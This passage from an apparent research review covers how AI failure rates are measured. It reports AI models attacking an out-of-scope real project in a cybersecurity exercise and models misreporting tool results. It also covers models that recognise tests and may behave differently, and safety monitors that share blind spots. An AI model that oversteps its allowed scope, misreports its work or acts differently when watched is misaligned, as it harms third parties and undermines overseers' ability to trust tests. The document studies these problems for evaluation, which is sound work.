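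Effects can accumulate, even if a factor of 1.5 seems small next to the differences between Claude Code's kinds of work. The statistical model adds effects on the log-odds scale, so four conditions that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together raise them about fivefold, turning a rate of 0.29% into about 1.5%. The same condition can also have opposite effects on different models. Adding material irrelevant to the task increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly changed it in Google's. A correction measured on one developer's models could therefore make the estimate for another developer's models less accurate.

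The size of an effect also depends on what counts as a failure. In one workplace, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless their goals conflicted with the user's, in which case they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues consider that response possibly benign.

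The absolute rates in this experiment have little meaning because the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the tests and changed the scenarios until some appeared. A scenario chosen because it produced failures will probably produce fewer after almost any change, and this drop is easy to mistake for the effect of the condition that changed. The researchers reduced this problem by trying out each revision on randomly chosen models and factor settings. This makes the comparisons between conditions more trustworthy, but they doubt that the results carry over to more natural settings.

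UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A failure that takes many steps might never appear in a test that stops the agent early.

### A replayed incident

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real, unrelated software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact interval from 10% to 36%. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The 21% applies to those conditions. A developer can't reweight it to estimate the rate for customers who use a model with its safeguards on, because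 no runs had safeguards.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute then replayed the incident from just before the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to include more and more evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

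The added evidence did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers instead asked it directly, about four edits were enough for the model to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit instruction not to attack lowered the rate substantially, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact interval 2.5% to 31%).

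Asking a model what it would do takes much less effort than running it through a long task, but here the model's answers were a poor guide to its behaviour. A tester could easily have assumed that the model would stop once it had evidence that the target was real, and its answers would have supported that assumption. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also often attacked in conditions where they stated that an attack would cause harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

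Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. They recorded how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to see why the other runs stopped before that step.

| Model | Runs that reached the final step | Main stated reason for stopping |
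|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same measured rate, but for different reasons. In an environment with fewer obstacles, GPT-5.5's rate would probably rise, while Opus 5.5's might not. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, and many runs contained a mixture of them, but they provide some information about new environments that the rate does not. Opus 4.8's rate might also have been higher in longer tests, because it often reached the limit on how much text it could process.

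### When the model suspects a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and this awareness can distort the measured failure rate in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, in which case the test overestimates the rate. A model that recognises that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, and the test then underestimates the rate.

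Both problems occurred in the 100 exercises. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its rate of 32% may therefore differ from its rate in a real exercise. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Later Anthropic models attacked far less but recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than better recognition.

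By December, it was even more common for models to recognize that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

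The reweighting formula can be applied to such recognition by treating "suspects a test" and "does not suspect a test" as two environments. For example, a model might fail in 0.1% of tasks in the first and 2% in the second. If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks, the measured failure rate is about 0.18%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, its failure rate in use is about 1.8%, ten times higher. Such recognition also makes a test without failures weaker evidence. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without failure but suspects a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not suspect one. The upper limit on its failure rate in that environment is then 7.2%, compared with 0.3% if it had not suspected a test in any of the 1,000 tasks.

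That calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every suspicious run as worthless. A model that mentions the possibility of a test may still act as it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that some models say they are in a simulation during real use. If a model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, its suspicion doesn't bias the test. Besides the share of suspicious test runs, a developer therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour and how often it occurs in real use.

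Estimates of how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour are hard to find in published reports. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations during automated audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the model's safety report, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection seems right, because the audit's failure rates are too low if awareness made the model more careful in those transcripts and too high if it made the model treat the consequences as unreal.

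Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often in it than in the standard open-source tool it was based on. The institute also ran tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code through the simulation, which helps to show whether models recognise a test from the task or from the simulated surroundings. Anthropic now starts some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If they do so without mentioning it, a drop in how often they voice suspicion would not prove that a test had become more realistic.

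Until someone measures these effects, failures in a test should count for more than their absence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation. A test without failures is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model often recognises tests. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It called the result encouraging but could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had influenced their behaviour.

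### Modelling the operating conditions

The weights in the reweighting formula depend on how often each condition occurs. Engineers already write down the conditions that self-driving cars and trains are designed for, called the operational design domain, and Khlaaf wants to extend this practice to AI. These descriptions usually list which conditions can occur without estimating how often, so Wiesbrock proposes adding the probabilities.

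The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. For a train that detects obstacles on the line, the ontology includes the type of track, the signals, the weather and nearby vehicles. Engineers divide each property into a few ranges, such as short and long stretches of track, so that every situation falls into exactly one class, and then assign each class a probability. For example, if three in seven animals in photographs are dogs, and a third of dogs are black, black dogs get a probability of one in seven. The developer draws test cases according to these probabilities and uses the usual formulas to calculate the number of tests needed for a required accuracy.

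A realistic model has far too many classes for engineers to estimate the probability of each one separately. Wiesbrock therefore asks them only for the probability of each property by itself, and for simple functions that describe how properties such as temperature and season influence each other. An algorithm then calculates a complete Bayesian network from these.

The dependence between the properties can matter as much as their separate probabilities. Suppose 10% of a coding agent's tasks involve a live database, 10% are done without backups, and the agent loses data permanently in 5% of the tasks that meet both conditions. If the conditions are independent, they coincide in 1% of tasks and the rate of permanent loss is 0.05%. If the customers without backups are the same ones who let the agent work on live data, the conditions coincide in 10% of tasks and the rate is 0.5%.

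Wiesbrock would keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class, but admits that it is hardly possible to do this systematically with realistic resources. A poor approximation of real use can be worse than none, although Wiesbrock claims that any approximation is better. Assuming that 80% of the animals are dogs gives an accuracy of 87%, while giving cats and dogs equal weight gives 90%, which is closer to the true 90.7%. The method seems best suited to systems like trains, where timetables and weather records can supply the probabilities. The developer of a coding agent has records of past use, but the mix of uses can change when a new group of customers arrives.

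### Conditions missing from the list

A stronger objection is that no list of conditions is complete. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. It has since added a misconfigured cybersecurity exercise that has no permitted solution. An impossible task is an obvious condition to test in hindsight, but Anthropic added it only after an incident. Even the conditions on a list can have too many combinations to test. The 12 factors in the UK AISI experiment allow about 7.4 million combinations of values, more than ten times the number of runs, so the researchers had to assume that the effects of the factors combine in a simple way.

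Reweighting is still useful despite this objection, because a missing condition biases the estimate only if it changes the failure rate and is more or less common in use than in the test. A developer can also estimate how much of real use the list leaves out. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 real tasks into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occur exactly once. The chance that the next task is of a kind not yet seen is then about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, by a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Even if the agent failed on all such tasks, they would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to its failure rate. This gives a number to the category that Kaplan and Garrick called "other". But 0.4 points is too much to ignore when the failure rate is 0.29%, and showing that the unseen share is below 0.01% would take a far larger sample.

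The formula also counts only the differences that the developer notices when sorting the tasks. Two requests to fix the same bug would count as one kind, even if only one of them reached the model after hours of failed attempts. A developer can do without a list by drawing test tasks at random from real use, with their full history, so that each condition is as likely to appear in the test as in real use, even if nobody has thought of it. This works as long as the customers and their tasks stay the same and the model cannot tell that it is working on a copy.

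## Studies that measure whether failures coincide

In the 1980s, software engineers began to test whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Airbus and the Swedish railways were already running pairs of such programs side by side and treating any disagreement as a sign of error.

### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without consulting one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

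If the versions failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one input, but they did so on 704. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Versions with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer keeps only a few digits. This mistake made each of their versions fail on 71 to 206 inputs, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. One of these versions failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

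Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had tested one problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and had concluded only that a system combining several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that the method fails.

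Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs.

Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times as many as independence predicts. This ratio understates the dependence, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly 85 of the expected 115 inputs. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, which do not include the poor one, two or more failed on 419 inputs, where independence predicts five. Ron and colleagues also found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. With 21 faulty programs, this is possible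 only if 16 of them all failed on the same set of inputs.

Those 16 programs came from several agents and all three languages, but they contained the same geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Using a different language or vendor did not prevent the mistake, because it was in the approach to the problem. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models may have been trained on the same discussions of it.

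Redundancy still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, as the other programs averaged 173 failures. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs.

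A broader study also found that failures were not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

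### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On another, whose questions mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

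Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by about two percentage points. It rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

As models improve, their errors can become more correlated even while the risk that they fail together falls. Suppose two models both fail on the same 2% of questions, and each also fails independently on a random 10% of the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.15, and both are wrong on 3.0% of questions. If better training cuts the random failure rate to 1%, the shared failures make up most of each model's remaining errors, so the correlation rises to 0.66, but both models are wrong on only 2.0% of questions.

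Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, up to two fifths of the apparent errors of a model that scores 95% may come from the key. Every other good model would appear to make the same errors, with the same answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 comparisons the judges were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Pairs of judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. By the design-effect formula, the three judges had an effective sample size of 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges based on older and smaller models, the correlation between errors was about 0.2, but they were right only 63% of the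 time.

These correlations can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 comparisons and had the ten smaller judges vote on each comparison. In 28% of the samples, one set of responses seemed significantly better than the other if every vote counted as separate evidence, but not if each comparison counted once.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a pool is wrong on the same question. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, can get such a question right. Chen ran 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition maths problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%, interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicts 2.3%, which understates the observed rate by a factor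 of about two. This factor is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems. A mistake in the answer key, or in the program that compares answers with the key, would also look like a failure of all 67 models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older models in forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77, and compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between models may arise even if they forecast independently, because their errors are all measured against the same outcome. For example, three independent forecasters who all give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

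### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

The studies described so far compare systems of the same kind, but Yang compared different kinds of check on the actions of AI agents. The test set contained 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a check should block them. One check was a set of 174 text patterns that flag risky commands, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

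Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. Both judges missed 29 of these actions (5.2%), compared with about six expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions. Both the rules and one of the judges missed seven actions (1.3%), compared with about eight expected under independence.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that a stack is worth:

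$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that get past every layer, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If the layers fail independently, $n$ equals the number of layers. For the two judges, $n$ is $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3, and for the rules plus a judge it is about 2.1. If two layers have equal miss rates and always miss the same actions, $n$ is 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible $n$ is above 1, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result.

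Two of the 560 dangerous actions got past all five layers, a rate of one in 280. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, which assumes that they fail independently, predicts about one in 280,000. Together, the five layers protect about as well as 2.3 independent layers would.

These numbers rest on very few joint misses. The rules and the judge had seven, and their interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5 layers. The rules and another judge had only two, and their interval, from 1.4 to 2.5, overlaps those of several pairs of judges. Two of 560 dangerous actions got past all five layers, so the true share could be from 0.04% to 1.3%. No pair passed Yang's planned test of whether the rules and each judge were independent to within a factor of two in the odds. The data show no dependence between the rules and the judges, but they do not establish independence.

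The results also depend on whether sending a dangerous action to human review counts as catching it. One judge sent 47 of the dangerous actions to review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these count as caught, as in the figures above, and 9.8% if they count as missed. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, each time in favour of the judge that sent actions to review most often.

The rules were also tested on examples their developers had already used, since the developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and added patterns after seeing another. On the third collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. On a fourth, from a different research team, every layer missed most of the actions, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Nobody in the study tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew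 the patterns could write a command that matched none of them.

Even so, the study gives a practical reason to measure a whole stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to human review as misses. But a group of three judges already caught every additional action the pack caught. A developer who compared only the separate miss rates would have counted the pack as an improvement to the stack.

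### Hard cases or a shared blind spot

Two AI judges might miss the same action because it is hard for anyone to recognise, or because similar training gave them the same blind spot. Adding a human reviewer would probably help more with shared blind spots, because the reviewer would catch those actions but miss many that are hard for anyone to recognise.

Yang tried to separate them by giving each dangerous action a difficulty score, the share of other layers that missed it, and comparing the two judges only on actions of similar difficulty. When the score was based on the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% or 62% of the pair's excess joint misses, depending on how Yang counted referrals to review. When Yang added the rules to the score, the shares fell to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses reveal little about what judges find hard.

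More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity, because difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model is relative to a population of systems. Suppose all AI judges miss the same ten commands because of how companies train them, while rules and people catch all ten. Difficulty then explains all the joint misses if we measure it on AI judges, but none if we measure it on rules or people, because the commands are easy for them.

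Hossain and colleagues adjusted the strongest judges' errors for difficulty, measured by how often the smaller models failed, and the average correlation stayed almost the same (0.465 before and 0.467 after). Strong models may share blind spots, or the comparisons they get wrong may differ from the ones weak models get wrong. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that failures in two runs without any safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and that no pair of the seven safeguards they tested had measurably more correlated failures than that. Difficulty explained much of the remaining correlation.

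Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure shared mechanisms more directly. They compressed 38 models' written answers to open-ended questions, on the idea that text from two models with similar habits compresses better together than apart. They then tested the models on ten other benchmarks and measured how much each pair agreed on wrong answers beyond what would be expected from the pair's error rates and from how strongly each wrong option attracted the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, this excess was 0.17 for the most similar fifth of the pairs and 0.09 for the least similar fifth. The association held after they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 between the models' difference and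 their excess agreement. They observed the models' similarity and did not vary it, so the result does not show that making two models more different would make their failures more independent.

Ghanem, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing how often a checking model misses flaws in code written by another model with how often it misses flaws that someone planted independently. If the checker misses more of the other model's own flaws, the two models probably share a blind spot. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, however, so the testers would still need to match them for difficulty. To detect shared training data, Ghanem suggests planting recognisable content in public sources and seeing which models pick it up. Neither proposal has results yet.

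Testing can also increase the proportion of faults that programs share. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults in their programs involved two or more versions. They suggested that compilers and ordinary tests may remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the shared ones. The same may be true of AI models trained and tested on similar material.

### What redundancy gains

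The studies suggest that redundancy reduces failures, but by less than it would if components failed independently. The table compares the average failure rate of a single component with the combination's measured failure rate and the rate predicted under independence. For the three AI judges, the prediction is calculated from their average accuracy.

| Combination | One component | If independent | Measured |
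|---|---|---|---|
| Three agent-written programs, majority vote (Ron and colleagues) | 0.039% | 0.00003% | 0.013% |
| Five programs for coding problems, majority vote (Nogueira and colleagues) | 12% | about 5% | 9% |
| Three AI judges, majority vote, general comparisons (Hossain and colleagues) | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| The same three judges, safety comparisons (Hossain and colleagues) | 29% | 20% | 32% |
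| Two AI judges, either can block (Yang) | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge, either can block (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Only the last combination did about as well as it would have if its components failed independently. But all except the fourth did better than an average component, and a developer who has no better estimate can halve the miss rate by adding a second judge.

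The average component may be the wrong comparison, since a developer could use the best one instead. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single model. On a mixture of fairly easy questions, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have reached 96.7%. The best automatic chooser that Chen built closed 9% of that gap, and the others matched the best single model or did worse.

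This objection is weaker for rare failures. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, any of the 27 programs without failures would have done better than the average vote. But the developer had only the results of the 200 acceptance tests, which all 48 programs had passed, including the one that later failed 10,469 times. When failures are too rare for tests to show which components are better, voting protects against relying on a bad one.

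Independent errors are also of little use if a component performs badly. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest judges and the smaller models. Adding five small models to six strong judges doubled the effective sample size from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

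If any layer can block an action on its own, the whole stack misses no more often than its best layer, provided each layer behaves the same way when the others are present. This limit isn't guaranteed when the layers vote. In the fourth row of the table, the majority did slightly worse than the average judge, though with 300 comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

### Teams that check less than one agent

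That assumption can fail for AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible with the patients provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

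On Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and five points or less on two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Each agent on a team had its own part to finish, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

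An invented example shows how a team can test less reliably than a single agent if each member tests less often. If an agent working alone runs a full test 90% of the time, but each agent on a team of eight programmers does so only 10% of the time, the chance that anyone on the team runs one is 57%, even if they decide independently. Using the solo rate in a formula for combining failures would therefore give the wrong result even if the failures were uncorrelated.

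The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. The gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, adjusting for the same three behaviours reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis cannot show that they caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's final score, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

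The effects of changing how the team worked are better established, because the researchers assigned those changes at random. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. When one programmer was responsible for overall safety and had authority to change anyone's code, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 percentage points on average, but the recommender's safety score rose by less than two points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gains to 32 points for sepsis and about nine for the recommender. All the agents ran on Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

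## Observations of deployed systems and of incidents

Srinivasan and colleagues designed the tasks for their teams of agents, as researchers do in most experiments. Only ordinary use shows how often an AI system fails in practice, and by then its developer has already released it. OpenAI has tried to get round this by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will fail, then checking the forecast against what happened after the release.

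### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep the conversation up to and including each message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list and adds any it finds. The researchers then freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each answer. The share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

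The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories on its list, eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as harmful, such as hate speech. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest conduct, such as telling users that work is going on in the background when it isn't. The sample left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates apply only to the remaining conversations.

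The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecast before any of them had seen the results. They registered a first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. On April 20, a day before they looked at the real rates, they replaced it with a forecast from an improved simulation. They reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models afterwards.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three successive releases, the real rates in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, and the older test did so in 7.

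The two methods disagreed on only five of these changes, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right on all five about one time in 16, so the evidence for the simulation is weaker than 12 against 7 suggests. Three of the five changes were in extremist content, where no model had ever failed the older test, so that test couldn't show whether the failure rate was rising or falling.

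In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between forecasts and real rates across 60 pairs was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because the categories differ so much in frequency. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers, and any method that predicts higher rates for the common misbehaviours will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

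Williams and colleagues had planned a formal comparison with that assumption. For each category they scored the forecast rate $p$ by how surprising it made the real count of $K$ incidents in $N$ answers:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, and the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours weigh most in this score, so two categories largely decided the result. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools much more often than GPT-5.2. It predicted 198 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 207, up from 65. But it forecast that the model would present as fact something its own reasoning treated as untrue only 127 times per 100,000. The real rate was 322, much closer to the previous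 rate of 268. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This difference is partly to be expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. A developer deciding on a release doesn't yet know which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those.

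The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance can't explain this gap. In a sample of 200,000 answers, for example, the forecast rate would correspond to three or four incidents, and the exact interval for four incidents reaches only about 5 per 100,000. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of that model's simulated answers would have found it before the release. The method could therefore detect the behaviour and still badly misestimate how common it would be in a later model.

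Agreement between the forecast and the measured rate also doesn't show that either is correct, because the same grader labels the answers for both. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 clean answers, these false alarms would raise both rates equally and make them agree more closely. Half of the 20 categories had measured rates below 20 per 100,000, so errors this rare could account for much of what the grader counted in those categories.

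### Imperfect simulation and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors with one extra measurement. After the release they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Call this rate $S$, the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations $F$, and the real rate $R$. Then

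$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{S}{R}\times\frac{F}{S}$$

$S$ and $R$ come from the same model and the same conversations, so $S/R$ measures the error of the simulation. $F$ and $S$ come from the same model and the same simulation, so $F/S$ measures the effect of changed conversations. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast right by luck. This happens, for example, if the simulation produces half as many failures as the real service and the old conversations lead to twice as many as the new ones.

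Imperfect simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this mismatch. If they are right about the cause, the next forecast should be better, but they have not yet published one that confirms it.

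Tools are harder to simulate. A web search gives different results a month later, and a developer can't let an untested agent act on live systems to see what it does. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff and asked a judge model to pick the real session from each pair of one real and one simulated. When the imitating model had no help, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, a library of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows only that this judge, which ran on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell them apart.

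Changes in conversations mattered less for the worst errors, but the rates still drift. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause. A developer who reports one failure rate for a released model is therefore averaging over weeks with different rates, and a forecast based on last month's conversations will probably be better than one based on last year's.

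The simulation also replays only one answer at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The simulation might still miss failures that build up over a long session, especially in agents that take hundreds of steps.

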